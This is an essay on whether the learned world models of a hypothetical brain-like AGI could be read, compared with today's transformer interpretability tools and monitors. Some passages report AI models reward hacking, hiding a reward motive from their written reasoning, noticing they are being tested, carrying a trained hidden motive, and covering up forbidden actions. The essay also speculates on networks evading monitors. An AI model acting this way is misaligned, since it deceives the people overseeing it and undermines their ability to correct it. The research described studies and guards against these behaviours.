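# Interpretability of the Learned World Models of Brain-Like AGI

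## What would there be to read inside a brain-like AGI?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained system has learned and how that produces its behavior. The field exists because engineers do not write the insides of modern AI systems by hand. They write a learning procedure and run it on a great deal of data, which produces billions of unlabeled numbers that work well. Much of the recent research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A brain-like AGI would be a different kind of system. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and a brain-like one would learn and reason by the same principles the human brain uses within one lifetime.

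Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so every claim about its insides is based on neuroscience and argument. Much of the argument comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has written a long series of posts on how such a system might work and go wrong.

### Two subsystems

In *Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part is useful before it has learned anything. The Learning Subsystem, roughly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, outputs noise at first and becomes useful through experience. It builds the world model, the learned structure that a person uses to predict, imagine and plan. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It holds fixed rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps", and it sends the Learning Subsystem its training signals, including reward. According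 to Byrnes, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status because their brainstems reward different things, even though their cortices run similar learning algorithms.

Byrnes calls the underlying claim "learning from scratch". *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (2022, revised 2026) estimates that it covers more than 90% of the human brain by volume, with the cortex and striatum making up about 80% and the cerebellum another 10%. On this view, the genome supplies no content to these regions, which start out like a neural network with random weights or an empty flash drive. The claim is narrower than the old "blank slate" because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns.

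Many people disagree with Byrnes. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and others think of the cortex as a network that evolution has already "pretrained". Connectionist modellers such as Randall O'Reilly agree with him. Byrnes finds it hard to say which view is mainstream, because few neuroscientists ask the question in this form.

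The evidence is suggestive at best. Some developmental researchers think that the brainstem, not the cortex, runs most newborn behaviour. The adult cerebellum also has about 50 billion granule cells, and a genome of under one gigabyte could hardly specify every connection among them. But Byrnes's confidence comes mostly from how many facts the assumption has helped to explain, which an outsider cannot easily check. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* cites a 2023 report by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types sits in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if specialised circuits evolved in those regions while the cortex stayed generic. The same essay calls the theory's details far from validated.

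The dispute matters for interpretability because, if the cortex has some innate concepts, engineers who copied its design might know in advance where those concepts are. If Byrnes is right, they would not know the location of any concept in advance.

### One decision, step by step

Byrnes gives the example of eating a slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake. At the first bite, the eater's world model already contains a concept like "me eating this cake", but nothing marks it as good. When sugar reaches the tongue, the Steering Subsystem's own taste circuit in the brainstem sends out signals for sweetness and reward. Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, then adjust so that the concept active at that moment now predicts those signals.

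Some time later the same person is wondering about dessert.

1. The world model forms a thought: "I'll order the *prinsesstårta*." Current perception and past learning limit which thoughts can form. The diner can imagine a cake on the table but cannot sincerely believe in one that is not there.
2. The Thought Assessors score the thought. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting one Steering Subsystem signal, such as a sweet taste, salivation or tears. One predicts valence, the overall worth of the thought.
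3. The Steering Subsystem takes in these scores, along with its own information about hunger, pain or nausea, and applies a fixed rule. Often it simply adopts the predicted valence. It can also override it: in a nauseous diner, even the plan to eat cake turns unpleasant.
4. If the resulting valence is high, the thought persists and begins to control behaviour, and the diner calls the waiter. If it is low, the thought fades and another one forms.
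5. The cake arrives, and learning corrects the scores. Each Thought Assessor shifts its prediction towards the signal that actually came. The world model learns separately, from its errors in predicting what the senses will deliver.

The Steering Subsystem has no representation of cakes, restaurants or debt, so it relies on the Thought Assessors to translate a complicated learned thought into a few quantities that its fixed circuits can use.

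The fifth step is ordinary supervised learning, and a stripped-down version of it fits on two lines. Let *zᵢ* be the activity of concept *i* in the current thought, and *wᵢ* the weight that one Thought Assessor gives to that concept. The assessor's prediction *p*, and the change in each weight once the true signal *s* arrives, are:

p = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Δwᵢ = η (s − p) zᵢ

Here *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose *η* is 0.25 and the true sweetness is 1. Two concepts are active at the first bite, "this cake" and "this restaurant", each with activity 1 and weight 0. The error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.25, and the next prediction is 0.5. After a second bite, both weights are 0.375 and the prediction is 0.75. The restaurant gets as much credit for the sweetness as the cake, and this won't change until the diner eats there without having dessert or has the cake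 somewhere else.

Real assessors would presumably be larger and nonlinear, but two of Byrnes's claims about the brain already show up here. The first is that whatever thought is active gets the credit, deserved or not. As an example, Byrnes retells the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's story of mistaking the first symptoms of flu for the start of a romance. The second is that once the prediction is good, the error is close to zero, so a concept that turns up later gets almost no credit, however relevant it is.

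*Social Agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this example. It suggests that Byrnes did not plan with a world model, but had picked up from other people an association between thinking about food and ordering it. If most human behaviour works like that, there is less foresight and more habit inside the system to read. Both accounts predict that he orders the cake, but they differ on whether someone could make a plan that nobody around them had ever demonstrated, and people do sometimes make such plans.

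### Four things one might read

"Reading the AGI" could mean reading any of four things, some of which would be much harder to read than others. People write two of them, and training produces the other two.

| What one might read | Where it comes from | In the cake example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning code | Programmers (in the brain, evolution) | The rule that shifts the weights after each bite |
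| Reward function | Programmers (in the brain, evolution) | "Sugar is good when hungry" |
| Learned values | Training | High valence on the thought of ordering *prinsesstårta* |
| Contents of the world model | Training | What the cake is, who sells it, what it costs |

The learning code is the easy part to read. Byrnes expects it to be fairly simple, as it is in today's deep learning, where a short procedure produces very complex networks. But someone who understood every line of it would know only how the system learns, not what it has learned, just as someone who has read a flash drive's manual doesn't know what files are on the drive.

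The reward function is the written rule that produces reward. In *New Version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where programmers can put whatever they like, so they could read most of it. Automated search might tune some of the numbers, though, and a Steering Subsystem might include a trained image classifier, which would be opaque. A bigger problem is that, in a brain-like design, the rule takes the Thought Assessors' outputs as inputs. Suppose the rule is a weighted average of two scores, one for "this satisfies curiosity" and one for "this is helpful". Anyone can look up the two weights, but nobody can tell from the source code what the second assessor has learned to count as helpful during training.

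Learned values are what the system has come to want, and they can come to differ greatly from the reward function. A person can badly want to get out of debt, though no innate drive is about debt. Learned values also differ from beliefs. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and knows from reading that it would produce very intense feelings, yet feels more or less neutral about taking it. The knowledge is in the world model, but no valence has attached to it. The same could happen in a machine, so an inspector who found an accurate belief that some action would bring enormous reward could not conclude from this alone that the machine wanted to do it.

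That leaves the world model, which is by far the largest of the four. It would hold everything from the usual colour of tyres to a feel for which trick to try on a certain type of mathematical problem. Some people would try to interpret it first. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes hypothetical tools that could read and edit only an AGI's world model, so that people could see what the system knows and add or remove concepts. The hope is that the model's contents share a consistent format, so that learning to read some of them would make the rest much easier to read.

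### Why the concepts carry no labels

When a dark blob expands in the upper part of a mouse's view, the mouse runs, because such blobs are often birds. The circuit that triggers the escape uses a visual system in the brainstem and bypasses the visual cortex, even though the cortex is very good at finding patterns. Byrnes argues that it has to, because the cortex finds its own patterns, and expanding dark blobs may not be among them. Even if they are, the genome doesn't specify which neurons will store the pattern, so it cannot wire those neurons to the legs.

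Programmers of a brain-like AGI would be in the same position. Suppose they want the system to be motivated to cure Alzheimer's disease. Early in training, its world model contains no concept of curing Alzheimer's. Later it probably does, somewhere in a huge data structure, but no variable in the source code is named for that concept, so the programmers cannot write a line of code that refers to it.

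They also might not be able to work out the location once and reuse it. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in how the cells of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for associative learning, connect to their inputs. Two AGIs that ran the same program from different random starting weights might likewise store the same concept in different places. An exact copy of a trained system would keep the original's layout until further learning altered one of them.

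Some of the contents may have no name. Byrnes gives the example of a charismatic salesperson who relies on thousands of learned rules of thumb that nobody, including the salesperson, could put into words.

Byrnes also writes that this data "will not be human-interpretable" because humans never put it there. That reason is insufficient, since biologists can read the genetic code, which nobody put there for people to read either. Learning from scratch means that the concepts arrive unlabelled and somebody has to label them afterwards. Byrnes largely concedes this a few paragraphs later, saying that people might understand any given entry with enough time.

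### The tools

Researchers have developed several methods for finding unlabelled concepts in today's networks, and all of them start from the activity levels of the network's neurons. The activity levels of *n* neurons at a given moment form a list of *n* numbers, which one can treat as a point *x* in *n*-dimensional space.

A **feature** is a direction or pattern in that space that corresponds to one property, such as "there is cake in this picture". If *d* is the direction, the strength of the feature is the product *d·x*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the simplest case the direction picks out a single neuron, but it usually involves many neurons.

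A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activity. They show the network thousands of pictures, some with cake and some without, record *x* each time, and fit weights that separate the two groups. If the probe then works on new pictures, the activity carries information about cake in a form that is easy to extract, though the network may not use that information. A Thought Assessor resembles a probe because it is also a predictor trained on the activity of a larger model, but the system acts on the Thought Assessor's output.

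To train a probe, people must already know what they are looking for. Examining neurons one at a time avoids this requirement, but is difficult because of **superposition**, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two read −0.5, so ignoring negative readings recovers the right answer. When all three are active at that strength, they cancel, and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only if the features seldom occur at the same time, which is true of most things in the world. Because each neuron responds to several unrelated features, its activity alone does not reveal which one is present.

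A **sparse autoencoder** tries to undo this. It is a second network that rewrites the activity as a short selection from a long dictionary of candidate features. One part turns *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative, and another part turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂*. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. In the toy case above, a good dictionary would have three entries for the two neurons. The dictionary can be learned without a list of concepts supplied in advance, but a person still has to look at what activates each entry and guess what to call it.

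In a **causal intervention**, researchers change the activity directly. They might delete the cake direction from a system that is about to order dessert, or add it while the system is looking at an empty plate. If the behaviour changes as expected, the system was probably using that direction rather than merely containing it. Careful experimenters also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance will alter what a network does.

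### From finding a concept to predicting behaviour

A direction that a probe or an autoencoder finds may not represent the concept of cake, even if it activates for cake. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how features in language models that had looked precise proved much vaguer on closer inspection. One that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to religion. To confirm the cake feature, researchers would have to test it on pies, birthday candles and people who call an exam "a piece of cake", look for cakes that it misses, and then intervene on it to see whether it plays the causal role they expect.

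Predicting behaviour takes more than finding the right concept and seeing that it is active. When the concept of cake is active, the system may be about to order a cake or warn a diabetic off one, or it may just be remembering a party. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the rest of the thought, the valence attached to it, and whatever the Steering Subsystem is adding at that moment. The last two matter because a nauseous diner and a hungry one can have identical world models and think the same thought about the same cake, yet only the hungry one will order it.

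The difference matters little for cake, but people who worry about AGI would like to run the same check on a concept such as deception. That concept would be active whether a system was planning to lie to its operators, had caught somebody else lying, or was reading a spy novel.

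## How readable are transformers today?

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large transformer produces its answers, but researchers can now interpret a fair amount of what happens inside one. The evidence comes from experiments, unlike most of what can be said about brain-like AGI. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which studies its own Claude language models with complete access to their internals. Outside researchers can repeat this kind of work only on models whose weights are public.

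### What a transformer exposes

A transformer-based language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a bank of neurons processes each token's list separately. After the final layer, the last token's list determines how likely each possible next token is. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

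Training sets a transformer's weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's developers can record every number it computes. They can also run the same text again and get the same activity, apart from tiny rounding differences, or change one number partway through the computation and see what happens to the answer.

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a transformer. But a complete recording is a huge table of numbers, and because of superposition, they cannot read it one neuron at a time.

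### Following a computation from step to step

The most detailed readings so far come from a method called circuit tracing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers first trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original's neurons. As in a sparse autoencoder, few features are active at once, and many match something a person can name. The researchers then ran a prompt through the replacement and graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They removed the features that contributed little and manually grouped the rest by meaning.

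A graph like this is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they suppressed or boosted the groups of features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained both a two-step path through Texas and a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, found using a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features play the role their labels suggest, at least in this prompt.

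Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features altered the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned or the replacement model had no features for the planned words, and the researchers could not tell which. Someone who looked for a dangerous plan and found nothing would likewise not know whether there was no plan or the method had missed it.

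Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Part of the gap arises because the replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graphs include the mismatch as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention steps as given, so a graph can show how the model used information from an earlier token but not why it attended to that token.

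### Turning activity into sentences

A circuit graph needs a trained researcher to read it. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, produces ordinary sentences instead. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle stage is a piece of text rather than a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy takes the activity *h* at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second copy sees only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activity as *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, and the researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

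FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activity over many texts. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation never gets into the text. Nobody knows how much of the missing variation matters.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of documents and then penalised large departures from that starting point. Afterwards, they tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is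 in the plain meaning of the words.

Researchers have already used the tool to solve at least one puzzle. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user was "really" a Russian speaker, long before any Russian appeared in the answer. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found that someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The case is convincing because the researchers could check the training data, which is outside the model.

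A reading is harder to check when it concerns something the model has not said. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the descriptions indicated that Claude was treating a task as a test. They did so in 16% of runs of a safety test about destructive actions in coding, though Claude never mentioned a test in those runs. They also did so for 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. Since nobody can observe directly whether the model registers a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should affect whether it does. For example, they rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, and the measured awareness fell as expected.

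Anthropic also tested the tool in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor then had to name the motive without seeing the training data responsible. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, though the motive affected much of the model's behaviour.

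The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, for the rabbit couplet, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean royal records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. By comparing descriptions with the input text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. Statements about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the input text in this way, and these patterns may not hold for them.

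They therefore intervened again. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words throughout a description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity as it ran. At a high enough strength, the couplet's rhyme changed about half the time.

### Cheaper readings

The sentence-writing tool generates hundreds of tokens for each token it reads, so running it over every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Two other methods need much less.

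The Jacobian lens gives words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change to each number at an earlier stage would change each number at a later one. Averaging many of these tables gives a fixed matrix for each layer, and multiplying the layer's activity by this matrix gives a list of words for the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version that mostly discards activity that gives poor readings. In their early tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

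*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this kind of content to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's walk-through of the research, discusses an experiment in which a model seemed to use the fact that a text was in Spanish both to process the language automatically and, separately, to report the fact and reason with it. The experiment's intervention disrupted only the reporting and reasoning. A tool that finds reportable concepts may therefore miss knowledge that the model uses but cannot state.

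The other low-compute method is the probe, which needs little more than one multiplication for each reading. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire trained probes to detect this signal in real time. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. More importantly, these probes will not catch a problem that nobody thought to train them on.

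### The retreat from complete explanation

Much of this research originally aimed to take a network apart and explain all of it. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted during 2025 from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on safety problems, using experiments to measure progress. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders when they were used for practical tasks rather than to reconstruct activity. One possible reason is that their dictionaries have gaps, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unpredictable. A dictionary can reconstruct most activity well and still have no entry for the concept that somebody needs. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda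 also credits a success at Anthropic, which used interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activity into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey says they can catch problems that people would miss by reading a model's output, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

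Lindsey's reasons include new demand for interpretability, so this is not simply an admission of defeat. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was going on inside the model at the time. A partial reading can help answer that, but it cannot show that a model has no other dangerous tendency, as a complete explanation might have done.

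### Written reasoning

The easiest part of a modern language model to read is often its "chain of thought", the text it writes before its answer. This text can be informative because, on hard problems, it is often part of the computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row for each token. A longer calculation has to continue across tokens, and writing down the intermediate results is a natural way to carry them forward.

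On easier problems, models need not write out their reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin without writing anything about Texas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a more worrying case, in which a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions shows that even numbers earn a reward. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its internal activity did mention the reward. When the researchers edited those descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the resulting change to the model's activity, it gave odd numbers more often. A random change had less effect.

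A model's written answer can also leave out information that the model represents internally. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Circuit tracing showed that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied mostly on that earlier result. Someone who read only the reply would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

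Written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Developers could also make written reasoning less informative by penalizing reasoning that looks bad, because a model may then learn to write better-looking text while its underlying computation stays the same.

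### What makes a transformer readable

Current methods depend on a handful of properties that another kind of system might not share:

- The weights stay fixed during use, so a feature that researchers label today still means the same thing tomorrow.
- Developers can record all of the activity, with no sampling and no noise from instruments.
- They can rerun the same input on as many copies as they like and change one thing at a time.
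- The computation goes through the layers in a known order, and each token has a single list of numbers at each layer, so researchers know where to attach their tools.
- The model learned from human writing, so many of its concepts already have names, and a copy of the model can act as the translator.
- On long problems the model often writes down intermediate steps in a human language, though it does not have to write all of them.

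## Why might a brain-like system be easier or harder to read than a transformer?

A brain-like AGI would keep some of the properties that make transformers readable and lose others. If it ran on ordinary digital chips, its developers could still record every number inside it, save a copy and rerun that copy. But its weights would keep changing, and it would not have to write down any of its reasoning. It would also have a separate module for reward, which language models lack. The case for its being easier or harder to read rests mostly on argument, with some evidence from brains and today's networks.

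### Would anything be easier than matrices?

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that there is probably no other kind of AI that would be easier to follow than deep learning. Critics often imply that there is when they complain that deep learning produces "giant inscrutable matrices", huge grids of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can follow.

1a3orn's argument begins with the claim that general intelligence seems to need a vast number of simple, connected units. Humans became clever by growing more neurons, which made childbirth more dangerous, and clever birds did it by packing smaller neurons more tightly. Neural networks took a few years to overtake the translation and image recognition systems that programmers had spent decades writing by hand. 1a3orn admits that this evidence is not proof. It also does little to distinguish a brain-like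 AGI from a transformer, because both would consist of connected units.

1a3orn thinks that systems built on synchronous matrix operations are by far the easiest to study of all the connected systems known to work. In a transformer, all the neurons in a layer update together, at a step the programmers have defined. Biological neurons each fire at their own time, and some connections strengthen or weaken depending on which of the two neurons fired first. A snapshot of such a system could miss information carried by the timing. If engineers also built the artificial neurons as physical devices, even reading the strength of one connection might be a lot of work.

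These are mostly problems with hardware and timing, and a brain-like AGI need not inherit them. Byrnes, for example, discusses brain-like AGI running on a silicon chip. Someone replying to 1a3orn suggests that asynchrony is a detail engineers could leave out, and adds that nobody has experience interpreting a capable asynchronous network because nobody knows how to program one. If spike timing turns out to be essential, developers could still log every spike in a simulation, though they would have far more to analyse. Running the system on specialised analogue chips would make it considerably harder to read.

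Finally, 1a3orn claims that the difficulty comes from what a network has learned. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 does has to represent everything people write about, including things that never happened, and 1a3orn expects any such model to be hard to interpret at first. John Wentworth had made a similar argument about models built from explicit causes and probabilities in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022).

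This is partly right. If a system stores the answers to *k* yes-or-no questions, and none can be worked out from the others, it needs at least *k* bits in any format. But that only sets a minimum size, and a large store of facts can still be easy to use. An encyclopedia holds many facts, and anyone can look up penguins in it. A transformer has no index, and because of superposition the neurons that respond to penguins also respond to unrelated things. Another commenter objected that quirks like this cause much of the difficulty in interpreting transformers, and 1a3orn conceded that the post had said too little about them.

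A later reviewer thought that Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features, had made 1a3orn's thesis more credible. The work showed that people can partly read a transformer's matrices, but it could not show that every alternative would be harder to read, since nobody had an alternative to test.

A brain-like AGI that knew as much as a transformer would be about as hard to read if the difficulty came only from the subject matter. Any difference has to come from how each design organizes its knowledge.

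### Beliefs and wants in separate places

A brain-like design would store beliefs and desires in different parts of the program. A language model's knowledge and behavioral tendencies both come from the same weights, and it has no variable reserved for goals, so Goodfire had to train probes to find the signal that accompanies reward hacking. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the reward function and know which variable carries valence, so they could log the valence of every thought without interpretability research.

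AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, gives some idea of how useful such a log would be. The program estimates its chance of winning from each position, so its engineers could follow that estimate during a game, though they could not see the reasons for it. They knew what the number measured because AlphaGo received reward only for winning. With a brain-like AGI, however, a high valence would show that the system liked its current thought, and engineers would still have to read the thought to find out what it liked.

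The separation also has to survive training. In the two-line model of a Thought Assessor, a prediction error changes only *wᵢ*, the weight that the assessor gives to concept *i*. The concept itself stays as it was. Engineers might find, though, that the system performs better if the same error also adjusts the world model, which is how people normally train a network with several parts. A weight *θ* inside the world model would then change by

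Δθ = η (s − p) (w₁ ∂z₁/∂θ + w₂ ∂z₂/∂θ + …)

Here ∂z₁/∂θ is how much the activity of concept 1 changes when *θ* changes slightly. Each bite of cake would now change what activates "this cake", in whichever direction makes the sweetness easier to predict. After enough meals, the concept might respond to anything sweet. An inspector would then have to separate what the system believed about cakes from what it enjoyed.

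In the comments on the post, 1a3orn agrees that separate world models and value functions would probably make a system easier to interpret, if they do not share these corrections. The brain may not fully meet that condition, because dopamine, which carries much of its reward signal, reaches the frontal cortex as well as the striatum.

### Modules that stay put

A commenter who had spent years studying the brain accepted most of what 1a3orn wrote about neurons but thought brains are easier to read as whole systems. The substantia nigra, a cluster of cells in the midbrain, has much the same location and function across people and even species. The brain's long-range wiring is also largely in place before birth. The commenter compared a neuron to a house in San Diego with a cable that ends in one neighbourhood of Manhattan. Learning can move either end by a few buildings but cannot reroute the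 cable to Washington.

If this is right, it would help with monitoring. The commenter predicts, from intuition rather than experiment, that a person with electrodes in the brain could learn to feel less fear, but could not feel the same fear and hide it in another region, even after practising with a live view of the recordings. An artificial network has more freedom to put the same function in another place, or in several places at once, so it might have more ways to evade a monitor if it were under pressure to do so.

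1a3orn replied that the substantia nigra is more than half a billion years old and that most of the animals that had one were not very bright. Cleverer animals, 1a3orn added, have more cortex, which looks much more uniform and flexible. The commenter thought this was exaggerated, because human evolution enlarged the prefrontal and language areas in particular. The commenter also argued that an infant with extra visual cortex in place of half its prefrontal cortex would grow up good at seeing and terrible at planning.

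A third participant pointed out that artificial networks have fixed wiring too. Training changes only the strengths of their connections, yet they can learn a huge variety of things. I found no good answer to this objection in the exchange, and the objection limits what the modules can offer.

An inspector can use fixed wiring to identify which region receives input from the eyes, but not which of its neurons came to represent cake. The substantia nigra is also a poor guide to learned concepts, because it belongs to the old, innate machinery that programmers would write by hand anyway. For the world model, modules would narrow the search to a region, but the inspector would still have to find out what the neurons there represent.

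### Reading brains with 1960s tools

Quintin Pope makes a more optimistic case in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). He asks the reader to imagine that an alien hands over a collection of AIs, each trained differently, some as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. Researchers have a few decades and 1960s technology to study them. They can't pause, copy or rerun any of the AIs, and can only see inside one by opening it up and inserting at most ten electrodes, each much bigger than the circuits it touches.

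Researchers have made more progress in reading and controlling brains than most people who know how hard neural networks are to interpret would expect. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that current delivered to certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward. A decade later, Robert Heath reported similar results in humans, and the method has worked in every vertebrate that researchers have tried. Pope also cites later successes, such as switching a learned fear off and on again in mice and roughly reconstructing images from people's brain activity. Evolution did not select for readable brains, so he concludes that designs that are both readable and capable must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aimed for them could do better.

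Pope offers several possible reasons why brains might be easier to read than artificial networks of the same size. One concerns dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. If the share is 10%, a concept stored in a single neuron disappears one time in ten. A concept copied across *n* neurons survives with probability

1 − 0.1ⁿ

which reaches 99.9% when *n* is 3. Dropout therefore pushes a network to spread its concepts out. Another reason is that brains have sparse connections. A neuron that can see the whole previous layer can assemble "tree" from scattered pieces, whereas a neuron with few inputs does better if one of them already means "tree". Brains also pay in energy for activity that spreads widely or lasts a long time, which favours compact computations.

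Pope suggests ways to test these ideas on ordinary networks. Dropout can't be the main cause of superposition, because networks trained without dropout show it too. Pope also allows that publication bias and overselling may make the brain results look more impressive than they are, and that neuroscientists have simply put in more work.

One reader objected that crude electrodes work on brains because brains are highly redundant, which helps them survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control them. The reader argued that artificial networks don't face this pressure and can compress what they know more tightly. Pope answered that having several easily activated reward centres would be a terrible defence against parasites, and that training often exposes artificial networks to more internal noise than occasional blows to the head cause in a brain. He added that if robustness does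 make a system readable, more reliable AI should also be more readable.

The reward experiments are the best evidence on Pope's list, but they mainly support the argument about separate places. Innate circuits have to deliver reward to a cortex whose learned contents aren't fixed in advance, so the genome has to specify fixed routes for it, which researchers can find with an electrode in animal after animal. Olds and Milner could make a rat want to return to a corner of its box without learning anything about what the rat believed about the box. Reading beliefs from the cortex is a separate problem, and the recordings are much less encouraging about it.

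### Thinking without words

The cortex has loops, so activity can pass through the same circuits as many times as a problem requires. A brain-like AGI would therefore not need to write out steps as a transformer does, and could work on a plan for hours without producing any text.

Developers could ask a brain-like system to keep a running commentary on its thinking. Many capable people report an inner monologue, which suggests that keeping one need not slow thinking down. But a tennis player can narrate a serve without the words helping to produce it. A commentary of that kind would be easy to read but not very informative, and transformers already have a version of this problem.

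A brain-like AGI could learn named concepts from the same books as a transformer. It would also learn continually from its own experience, and some of what it learned that way might have no name. Researchers' labels for its concepts could also go out of date as it kept learning.

Researchers have also spent years building interpretability tools for transformers and testing them on real models. A new kind of system would arrive without any of that work. Another reader of 1a3orn's post worried that if matrices are the most readable option, AI may move to something less readable just as it becomes more powerful.

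### Byrnes's four obstacles

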